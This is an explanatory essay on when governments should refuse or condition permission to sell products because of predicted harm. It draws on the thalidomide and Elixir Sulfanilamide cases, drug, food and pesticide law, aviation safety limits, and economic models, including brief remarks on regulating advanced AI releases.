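# Refusing or Conditioning Market Entry of a Product on Predicted Harm

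## Permission to sell and predictions of harm: the basic terms

Many products cannot lawfully be sold until a public authority has judged what harm they are likely to do. New medicines are the familiar example, and others include pesticides, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Entry control means any rule that makes lawful sale or release depend on a regulator's prior decision. The regulator predicts harm before the product has hurt anyone, and can refuse an applicant who meant no harm. The standard examples come from American drug law, which was shaped most by two drugs.

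### Thalidomide and Elixir Sulfanilamide

In early September 1960, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the U.S. federal agency that reviews medicines, gave Frances Kelsey an application to sell a sleeping pill. Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, was one of the agency's newest medical officers. The drug was thalidomide, already on sale in Europe, and the applicant was the William S. Merrell company of Cincinnati. In her account, which the FDA publishes, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors thought the file would be easy for a beginner. She suspected that Merrell thought so too, because the application was so poor. It contained about thirty doctors' reports on patients, most of them more like testimonials than studies. The chemist who reviewed the file with her found gaps, and the pharmacologist wondered whether the drug looked harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little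 of it.

The law gave the FDA sixty days to object, after which permission followed automatically. Kelsey and her colleagues told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, and they found that incomplete as well. In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that if the drug could damage an adult's nerves within a few months, it might well affect a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. She asked what Merrell knew about its use in pregnancy. Merrell had one study, confined to late pregnancy, and was unwilling to run another, though it offered to print a warning on the label. When the question came up again in September 1961, at a conference of Merrell's own clinical investigators,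 criticism of the FDA stopped because everyone could see that the data did not exist.

On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the agency that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide after reports possibly linking it to birth defects. Kelsey was surprised. She had not been thinking of missing limbs in particular, and she described her objections as theoretical and based largely on the fact that "there was no evidence that it was safe". *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports that about 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide by the time other countries had removed the drug.

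*Frances Oldham Kelsey*, a short official FDA biography, says she refused Merrell's thalidomide application because the evidence was inadequate. That is right in substance, but Kelsey's own account mentions no formal order of refusal. She describes a series of letters asking for more evidence, which ended when Merrell withdrew the application on 8 March 1962. The drug still caused some harm in the United States. The law exempted drugs under investigation, and Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, telling some of them that they need not bother much about keeping records. The FDA later found about seventeen affected births, roughly half of them traced to tablets obtained abroad, and Kelsey doubted that anyone would ever know the number of miscarriages.

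Twenty-three years earlier, the agency could not have sent such letters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, and its chief chemist found that the powder dissolved in diethylene glycol. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nobody checked whether the solvent was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that it was. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

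Massengill broke no law by selling an untested poison. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol. Ballentine notes that the agency could not have brought a charge if the company had called it a "solution". Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused the deaths.

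Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which barred any new drug from interstate commerce until an application for it was in effect and required the application to include full reports of the maker's safety investigations (copy hosted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018). According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, this changed the FDA's job from policing adulterated drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones. The maker had to submit evidence, but the agency did not have to approve anything. If it neither postponed nor refused the application, the drug became lawful on the sixtieth day, so FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, overstates the system a little by calling it premarket approval. Kelsey remembered staff prodding one another on day fifty-nine, and had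 heard that one application once took effect while somebody was "asleep at the switch".

The thalidomide scandal ended that arrangement. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold, and gave it 180 days to decide or to offer the applicant a hearing. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, makers also had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report adverse events after sale. The amendments tightened the exemption that Merrell had used by requiring animal tests before human ones, a named person responsible for each patient and, in most cases, the patient's consent. Proof of effectiveness was the most far-reaching of these demands, but it had little to do with what went wrong with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Reformers had been fighting for new drug laws for years, and the scandal got their bill passed.

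### Forms of entry control

Entry control varies in strength, as the example of an electric heater shows. Under *notification*, the mildest form, the maker tells the regulator that it is about to sell the heater, provides some details, and proceeds unless the regulator objects. Under *self-declared conformity*, the maker checks the heater against a published standard and signs a statement that it complies. This only just counts as entry control, because the regulator has made a decision about the standard but makes none about the particular heater. Under *third-party certification*, an independent body, often a private laboratory, checks the heater, which cannot be sold without that body's certificate. Under *government approval*, an official must approve the heater before it can be sold.

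Some statutes combine features from different points on this scale. The 1938 Act required a file of evidence, as approval does, but treated the regulator's silence as consent, as notification does.

Drug law since 1962 is a narrower kind of government approval, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation. Under it, the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. Firms need acceptable results to enter the market, so the regulator can dictate how they run their tests. The regulator also usually sets a higher bar than firms would set for themselves, so they test more than they otherwise would. Most of the cost therefore comes from the experiments, well before any official decides. Carpenter and Ezell take no position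 on whether that cost is worthwhile in medicine.

Regulators can also grant permission with conditions, rather than simply granting or refusing it. *Refusal* keeps the product off the market, though seldom permanently. Under the 1938 Act, for example, the agency had to revoke a refusal once the facts required it. A *condition* attaches a duty to the permission, such as monitoring or further study, and makes sense only if the risk that remains with the condition in place, called the residual risk, is acceptable. The same Act contains an early example for food. If germs might contaminate a class of food during processing, and the contamination could not be adequately detected after shipment, the agency could require permits with conditions on how the factory operated. It could suspend a permit immediately if the holder broke those conditions.

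A *restriction* limits permission to certain uses or buyers. Germany restricted thalidomide to prescription sale, mainly because of the nerve damage it caused, but doctors could still prescribe it to pregnant women. *Later withdrawal* ends a permission already in use. Kelsey called it "quite a tedious procedure", which was one of her reasons for settling every doubt before granting permission.

Regulators can also delay a product without refusing it. An FDA history notes that the 1938 Act let officials either formally block a drug or hold it up by requiring more data. Officials held up thalidomide this way but never formally blocked it. The difference was small for the applicant, Merrell, which wanted approval before Christmas because, it told Kelsey, sedatives sold best then.

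### Hazard and risk

A *hazard* is a property of a product that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Diethylene glycol is poisonous, and that hazard is the same in a car radiator as in a child's medicine, but the risk is far greater in the medicine.

Most of the difference lies in the dose and in who is exposed. Kelsey describes how pharmacologists deliberately gave animals enough of a drug to make them ill. Liver damage at a very high dose did not rule the drug out, because people might need far less of it, but it revealed a hazard and told doctors what to look for. Thalidomide shows why it matters who takes a drug. *Epidemiological Surveillance* records that in 1965, a few years after the disaster, a physician named Sheskin reported that the drug worked against a painful complication of leprosy. It was still as hazardous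 to a fetus as before, but a patient who cannot be pregnant does not face that risk and may benefit greatly.

Legislators can base a rule on hazard or risk, and Congress used both in the food provisions it passed in 1938. A poison that occurred naturally in a food counted against the food only in quantities that would ordinarily injure someone, which is a test of risk. An added poison that the maker could have avoided counted as unsafe in any quantity, which is a test of hazard. A hazard rule is much easier to apply because an inspector only needs to find the substance. A risk rule requires the regulator to predict how people will use the product and how much of it will reach them.

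### Burden and standard of proof

Kelsey had almost no data on whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The *burden of proof* is the rule that determines who loses when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Massengill could sell an untested solvent in 1937 because the government bore that burden. By 1961 the burden had shifted to the applicant, so the missing data kept Merrell from selling thalidomide.

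The *standard of proof*, a separate matter, is how convincing the evidence must be to support a finding. The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Thirty sincere testimonials would not meet that standard. The phrase applies only to effectiveness, and the statute has separate wording for safety. According to an FDA retrospective, pharmacologists had explained in the hearings before 1962 how a well-controlled study differs from the typical drug study of the day.

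The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof. A maker who bears the burden can still meet it with weak evidence if the standard is low, as the years between the Acts show. The 1938 Act moved the burden to the maker but did not specify what kinds of tests the maker had to run. Kelsey, who arrived in 1960, was shocked at the quality of the work that companies submitted in support of safety.

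The burden of proof can also shift when a product enters the market. Under the 1938 Act, the agency could keep a drug off the market just by finding that it had too little information to judge the drug's safety. To remove a drug already on sale, it had to find that the drug was unsafe or that the application contained an untrue statement. A gap in the evidence that could block a drug during the sixty-day review was therefore not enough to remove it afterward. The 1962 amendments narrowed this difference by letting the agency withdraw a drug when new evidence meant that it was no longer *shown* to be safe.

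### False approval and false refusal

A regulator who acts on predictions will sometimes make one of two errors. A *false approval* lets in a product that causes unacceptable harm, as when Canada approved thalidomide. A *false refusal* keeps out or delays a product that would have been acceptable. If thalidomide had been harmless, Kelsey's letters would have been a false refusal, and the victims would have been people who took fatal overdoses of barbiturates, the sleeping pills then in use. Merrell made this argument in April 1961, since a person could swallow many thalidomide tablets and usually survive. Kelsey thought the argument had some truth but did not outweigh what was still unknown about the drug.

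Statisticians classify such errors as type I and type II. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) defines them for a trial of whether a drug works: a type I error is concluding that an ineffective drug works, and a type II error is concluding that an effective drug does not. Trials commonly set the probability of a type I error at 5% and that of a type II error at 10% or 20%. Grieve objects that these figures are arbitrary and ignore the consequences of each error. In discussions of safety, the trial is usually looking for a harm, so a type II error means missing a real harm, which leads to false approval.

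*Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (2023) describes the FDA as permitting at most five incorrect approvals per hundred ineffective compounds studied. This 5% limit does not cap the share of approved drugs that are ineffective, which also depends on how many of the compounds tested are effective. Suppose companies test 100 ineffective compounds and 25 effective ones, and the trials detect 80% of the effective ones. Five ineffective drugs and 20 effective ones are approved, so a fifth of the approvals are mistakes. If only five of the compounds tested were effective, equally strict trials would result in the approval of five ineffective drugs and four effective ones, and most of the approvals would be mistakes.

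How many mistakes of each kind to accept depends on how much harm they do. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that society typically loses more when an effective drug is refused approval than when an ineffective one is approved, and would tolerate up to about a quarter of approvals being wrong. That may be reasonable for drugs that merely fail to work, but it gives little guidance on drugs that injure people, where a wrong approval can do much more harm.

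### Forecasts and verdicts

Refusing a product and convicting its maker of a crime are decisions about different things. A criminal court decides whether a particular person did a particular thing, usually with a particular state of mind, and punishes them if they did. A regulator predicts what is likely to happen to the people who will use a product. That prediction is a probability, and one outcome seldom proves it right or wrong. A product with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none, even though the forecast was correct. Accordingly, the grounds for refusal in the 1962 amendments concern the drug, its tests, its manufacture and its label, not the applicant's motives.

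The thalidomide file contains both a judgment about blame and a judgment about harm, and the two came out differently. On 25 May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Merrell, accusing it of apparently knowing about the nerve damage and not disclosing it forthrightly. Merrell's representative thought the letter slightly libelous. The FDA later investigated thoroughly whether Merrell had been negligent and, as Kelsey remembered it, could not establish anything. Her case for withholding permission did not depend on a finding of negligence. After the deaths of 1937, Massengill's owner said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part", but the elixir was deadly whether or not the company was responsible.

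A government that wants to control market entry has several decisions to make, roughly in this order. It must first decide whether to require permission or wait for harm. It must then decide how much predicted harm is too much, who must prove it and how courts will check, and how to predict harm from tests, calculations and comparisons. Finally, it must decide what it owes an applicant who intended no harm, what to order, and how it will find and correct its mistakes. Governments now face the same decisions about the release of advanced AI models, and Carpenter and Ezell expect that simply copying drug approval would work badly for these models.

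## When to require permission instead of waiting for harm

A government can control dangerous products without requiring permission to sell them. Under a liability system, anyone can sell anything but must pay for the injuries it causes. A seller who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and no official has to predict harm. Requiring permission is worthwhile only where liability fails or works too late.

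### Shavell's four factors

In the standard comparison, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that favor either liability or regulation.

The choice between requiring permission and relying on liability depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A firm usually understands its own product better than an official does, which favors liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. A regulator may know more when the danger shows up only in research that no single firm would pay for, or in combined data from many firms.

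Another consideration is whether the firm could pay for the harm. Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets and sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. A precaution that costs $4 million and removes the risk would leave society $6 million better off, but the firm will not buy it because it would save only $1 million in expected liability. Liability alone would make the precaution worthwhile only if the firm had at least $400 million in assets. Compulsory insurance would solve the problem only if an insurer would cover the whole $1 billion and could check whether the firm had taken the precaution.

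A rich firm may behave the same way if it can escape lawsuits. If the firm owned $1 billion but victims would sue and win only 30% of the time, its expected liability would be $3 million, still less than the cost of the precaution. Victims often do not know what made them ill, and some injuries take decades to reach a court. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, give the example of Sherwin-Williams, a paint maker that a California court ordered in 2019 to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint. The damage dated from the decades before the paint was banned in 1978. A firm that discounts future costs at 5% a year values a $1 billion bill due in forty years at about $142 million today.

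Liability usually costs less to administer than a permission requirement, because courts spend money only on products that have hurt someone, while a regulator has to examine the harmless ones too.

Shavell thought practice broadly followed these factors, with liability covering ordinary accidents and regulation covering serious hazards to health and the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack information and firms that may escape suit or run out of money take too little care. Using both is generally better, since a rule can set a minimum and liability can give better-informed firms a reason to exceed it.

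These arguments support regulation, but not necessarily a permission requirement. A legislature could order every firm to take the $4 million precaution and fine those that did not, without reviewing any product before sale. Requiring permission needs a further argument, for example that nobody yet knows which precaution to order.

### Reasons for deciding before sale

If a harm cannot be undone, even a risk-neutral regulator may do better to wait for information. Suppose a product would bring society $100 million if safe and cost it $300 million if unsafe, and there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Selling it now has an expected value of $20 million, so a regulator who could decide only once would approve it. But suppose a year of testing would settle whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. The regulator could then approve the product only if it is safe,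 so waiting has an expected value of $72 million before subtracting the cost of the test.

If sales would reveal the danger just as quickly as waiting, and a recall would limit the loss to $30 million, selling at once is worth $74 million, slightly more than waiting. The argument for delay therefore depends on the harm being hard to reverse and on information arriving without sales. In the thalidomide case, the decisive information came from countries that had allowed the drug. If every country had waited, someone would have had to run the missing tests to get it.

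The effects of some activities become clearer only once the activities are under way, when undoing them is expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies this problem, using a merger of two companies as its main case. It finds that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reopen its decision.

A firm that can sell a product without permission may also prefer not to investigate its harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, under a regulator who can act only after the product is on sale. The regulator can fine the firm for a known harm but not for an unknown one. When the expected harm is modest, an efficient regulator leaves a product of unknown harm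 on the market, so investigating can only expose the firm to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product of unknown harm, but a firm that reveals the harm loses its whole profit in fines. In both cases the firm gains nothing by investigating, so it does not investigate.

Requiring permission gives firms a reason to investigate their products, because under the kind of approval regulation Carpenter (2024) describes, a firm that stays ignorant of a product's risks cannot sell it. Figueroa and colleagues' model cannot show how much better this would work, because the regulator in it cannot examine products before sale. But approval also rewards firms for producing evidence that the regulator will accept, which may not be the evidence most likely to expose a danger. For example, Merrell submitted testimonials about thalidomide but had no study of its use in early pregnancy.

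Buyers' ignorance is another common reason for controlling market entry. Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, points out that an unsophisticated buyer of food or medicine may not be able to tell whether he has been cheated, so market forces may not drive out bad products. For example, a patient who recovers after taking a pill does not know whether the pill helped. By itself, this reason supports labels or independent ratings, which inform buyers and leave them free to choose. It supports refusing entry only when a label would not work or the harm falls on someone who did not choose the product. Merrell offered to print a warning about pregnancy, but a warning cannot protect the fetus of a woman who does not yet know she is pregnant.

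### The precautionary principle and its critics

People who want governments to act before harm is proven often appeal to the precautionary principle, a name for two quite different rules. In its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The usual example is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator may therefore act early but doesn't have to, and it must still consider cost.

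Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, a product that might do serious harm must stay off the market until its maker shows that it will not. The 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature comes close to this, since it would stop activities whose possible adverse effects people do not fully understand. Drug law also puts the burden of proof on the maker, but regulators do not wait until they fully understand every side effect.

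Precaution has a mixed record. Figueroa and colleagues credit it with keeping thalidomide out of the United States and with the international phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. But they consider the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners too cautious, because countries that allowed the sweeteners found little evidence of harm.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Refusing a product can also lead to serious harm, so a rule against risking such harm, applied consistently, forbids refusal too. Merrell's point about barbiturate overdoses was an objection of this kind. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

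One reply to Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle forbids everything is to confine the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and he accepts a version of this. Another is to treat it as a rule about who must produce evidence. A maker can then gain approval by producing enough evidence, so the principle no longer forbids everything. It still needs a reason to prefer the old risk to the new one. The value of waiting justifies that preference only when a mistaken refusal does less lasting damage than a mistaken approval. This is not always the case, since a patient may die while a good drug is under review.

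The philosopher Max More proposed a rival rule, the proactionary principle, in 2004. It makes freedom to innovate the default. Anyone who wants to restrict a product has to show that the danger is real and serious, and count the benefits the restriction would eliminate. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* gives this outlook some formal support. In its model of two competing lines of research with uncertain harms, liability and other tools that apply after the fact beat advance restrictions in most scenarios, although the best choice depends heavily on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits.

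The trouble with the proactionary view is that people may have to be harmed before there is evidence of danger. American drug law before 1938 put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict a product, as More would, and the evidence against Elixir Sulfanilamide came from more than 100 deaths. His rule is much easier to defend for products whose harms appear early, while few people are affected, and can be remedied.

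### What the 1962 amendments cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of entry control. In it, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 amendments to US drug law. Companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs made from a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

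To estimate how much of the drop the amendments caused, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Extended past 1962, the model predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than actually appeared. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

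Losing those drugs would have been a gain if most of them had been useless, so Peltzman looked for evidence that they were. If drug companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of the new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience, but sales generally held up. Expert committees in Illinois that chose drugs for public assistance patients listed 31% of the drugs introduced before the amendments and 27% of those introduced afterward. The American Medical Association's evaluations were more favorable to the law. Peltzman interpreted them deliberately harshly and counted 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70.

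Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market. Even on pessimistic assumptions about the older drugs, the amendments saved at most $150 million a year in wasted spending, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

The policy community gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly" reception, according to an essay hosted by the Cato Institute. There are good reasons to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. His model uses fifteen annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman attributes that fall to market conditions, but it could also have been the start of a longer decline, if chemists were running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide might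 also have made companies and doctors more careful whatever Congress did.

His comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss, because British companies drew on the same science. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The amendments probably reduced the number of new drugs, even if they did not cause the whole shortfall.

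That finding is weaker evidence about entry control as a whole than people often suppose. Peltzman left safety out of this study and wrote that its method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he reported that a separate analysis of those drugs made the law look worse. More importantly, he compared two forms of entry control. Even under the old law, the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market. If he was right, Congress required too much proof that drugs work, but it does not follow that it should have let companies sell drugs without permission and waited for injuries.

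Critics also object that entry control protects established firms. A $20 million test adds $2 to the cost of each unit for a company that sells ten million units, and $200 for one that sells a hundred thousand. Law describes a long-standing argument among economists that industries seek regulation because it keeps out new firms and new products. Peltzman found only modest support for this argument in the drug industry. He estimated that weaker competition cost consumers about $50 million a year, but thought the amendments were difficult to explain as a disguised cartel.

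Regulators can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by paying for some tests or requiring less of low-risk products. But liability also gives an unfair advantage, to firms with fewer assets to lose. In the earlier example, a competitor with $2 billion would buy the $4 million precaution because it would face the full $10 million of expected liability. The firm with $100 million skips the precaution and can therefore charge less than that competitor.

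### Models of approval, withdrawal and pace

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how governments can combine approval, later withdrawal and liability. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Tests gradually raise or lower the probability that it is good. The firm abandons the product if this probability falls far enough, and the product goes on sale if it rises far enough. People keep learning from its use, and the product comes off the market if the probability later drops too low. An unregulated firm would sell at once and never withdraw, since it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad.

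The best remedy depends on how much a good product benefits people whom the firm cannot charge, as when a vaccine slows an epidemic. If there are no such benefits, full liability is enough, because a firm that receives all the gains from a good product and pays for all the losses from a bad one chooses as society would. If the outside benefits are small, Henry and colleagues would add liability to approval, to stop firms from spending too much on testing unpromising products. If the benefits are large, they would drop liability and set an easier approval threshold than a planner who also controlled the testing would choose, because firms would otherwise test too little and give up too soon.

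Henry and colleagues see roughly this pattern in practice. Liability is the main control on ordinary products. Aircraft makers face lenient certification and a serious threat of liability, while drug companies face strict trials but few successful claims. Their aircraft example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which American authorities approved after less than two years of tests. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The model does not capture such losses well, because the regulator in it can set liability as high as it likes and can stop the damage by withdrawing the product. Lenient approval is harder to justify when the firm could not pay for the harm or the harm would continue after the product was withdrawn.

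Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow entry because they assume that withdrawal may be impossible. In their model each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming. A sector should switch when

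$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q* is the quality of the new (*N*) or old (*O*) technology and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the current probability that a disaster is coming (*μ*), the rate at which it would arrive (*λ*), the chance that the sector could not switch back (*η*), and the value of everything the sector would then lose. Here *δ* is the damage, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* is the rate at which each technology improves.

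Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should generally spread more slowly when the possible damage is large. As *g* for the new technology approaches the discount rate, the last term in the equation grows without limit, because a more capable technology also does more damage. A short delay sacrifices little of the benefit, since most of it lies far in the future. If the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

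In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. On those assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would cut the probability to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. These figures are not forecasts. The 20% is twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn of huge uncertainty about the parameter values.

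Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The same problem arises in Shavell's comparison when firms cannot pay damages or are not sued. The government could tax each sector for the harm that its firms ignore. If it cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can still improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it in the others.

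The case for delay also depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely, which would be a reason to try it in a few sectors first. They add that faster adoption can be better if regulation or something else can prevent misuse.

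## How much predicted harm justifies refusal

A government that requires permission to sell a product needs a rule for when to refuse permission. Legislatures have written four main kinds. A *hazard cut-off* bars any product with a named dangerous property, however small the risk. A *risk ceiling* bars any product whose risk exceeds a set level. A *balancing test* compares the product's harm with its benefit. A *reduction duty* requires the supplier to take every precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

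A hypothetical preservative shows how much the choice matters. Seventy million people eat bread containing it all their lives, and it gives each of them a two-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer. That comes to 140 cancers over about 70 years, or two a year. The preservative also keeps $30 million worth of bread a year from going moldy. For $1 million a year, bakers could halve the risk by using a tighter wrapper and half as much preservative. Suppose that preventing one cancer is worth $10 million and that everyone knows all these figures, although real regulators never do.

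### Hazard cut-offs

The best-known hazard cut-off is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958 for food additives and in 1960 for colors. An additive is unsafe under the clause if the government finds that it will "induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". A preservative that causes tumors in rats therefore fails, even if a wrapper halves the dose or the predicted cancer risk is only two in a billion.

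In January 2025 the FDA used the clause against a dye that it considered safe. Its order in the Federal Register (2025) ended permission to use Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. Male rats had developed thyroid tumors in two long feeding studies, published in 1987, that used diets of up to 4% dye. The FDA concluded that the tumors arose through a hormonal disturbance to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Researchers had found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs, and studies in people had shown no consistent effect on thyroid hormones. The FDA estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose that did not affect the rats' thyroid hormones was 35.8 milligrams, about 143 times as much, although the order gives the margin as 210.

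The FDA therefore found that the dye met the ordinary safety standard for colors, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", but still revoked its permission. Commenters argued that the rat tumors were irrelevant to people and that the agency should consider alternatives to a ban. The FDA agreed with much of the science but replied that the clause gave it no discretion. The order set 15 January 2027 as the end date for food and 18 January 2028 for medicines. The agency had already ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of thyroid tumors in rats, but its use in food remained legal until this order, 35 years later.

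That result is hard to defend as a judgment about Red No. 3, but a rule this crude has some advantages. Like other hazard rules, it is easier to apply than a risk rule, and companies cannot wear down a regulator by disputing the size of the risk. However, better knowledge of the risk cannot change the decision. The clause also takes no account of what replaces the banned additive, which might be worse in some way other than causing cancer.

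The European Union uses a less absolute cut-off for pesticides. Regulation 1107/2009 generally bars approval of an active ingredient that EU rules classify in category 1A or 1B as carcinogenic, mutagenic (damaging to genes) or toxic to reproduction. Category 1A covers hazards known largely from human evidence, and 1B covers those presumed largely from animal evidence. The Regulation also excludes ingredients that disrupt hormones in harmful ways, and some that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

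A carcinogen, but not a mutagen, can still gain approval if human exposure is "negligible", for example because workers use it in a closed system and almost none reaches food. A separate exception allows some otherwise excluded ingredients for up to five years if nothing else can control a serious danger to crops, but the most dangerous carcinogens do not qualify. EU experts may also discount animal tumors caused by a mechanism irrelevant to people, so evidence like that on Red No. 3 would not necessarily lead to exclusion. The invented preservative would fail if experts put it in category 1B, because people eat it every day.

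### Risk ceilings

Pesticide residues in the United States were once subject to a Delaney Clause too. In 1996 Congress moved them to a risk ceiling. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may set a legal limit for a residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". *Aggregate* means the agency must add up exposure to the chemical from food, drinking water and use around the home.

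For a chemical that is harmless below some dose, the EPA starts with the highest dose that did not harm animals in tests. It usually divides that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 adds another factor of ten for infants and children unless reliable data support a different margin. If the highest harmless dose in rats were 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, applying all three factors would give an acceptable human dose of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day.

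That method does not work for a carcinogen that may have no harmless dose. The EPA instead treats a lifetime cancer risk in the range of one in a million as negligible, so "no harm" means very little harm. The EPA considers its estimates too imprecise for fine distinctions and rounds them to the nearest power of ten, so anything up to about three in a million falls in that range. The preservative, at two in a million, would therefore pass without the wrapper. Under a strict ceiling of one in a million, it would pass only with the wrapper, which would bring its risk down to exactly that level.

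The $30 million of saved bread would not affect the decision. A preservative would pass or fail on its risk alone, whether it was useless or prevented a famine, and a risk of ten in a million would be too high. Congress made one narrow exception, which lets the EPA keep an existing residue limit above the usual ceiling if the pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a significant disruption of the food supply. Even then, the lifetime risk must not exceed twice what the agency would normally allow.

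The more serious a failure's consequences, the less likely aviation regulators require it to be. Under the American rules for airliners, a "catastrophic" failure, roughly one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board, "must be extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however small its calculated probability.

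The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents involved failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. Makers rely mainly on analysis to show that a design meets this limit, since nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours.

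A ceiling on the probability of each type of failure can still permit a substantial total risk. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 15 million hours altogether. A type of failure with a probability exactly at the ceiling would destroy one aircraft about every 67 years. If the design had 100 such types of failure, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every eight months.

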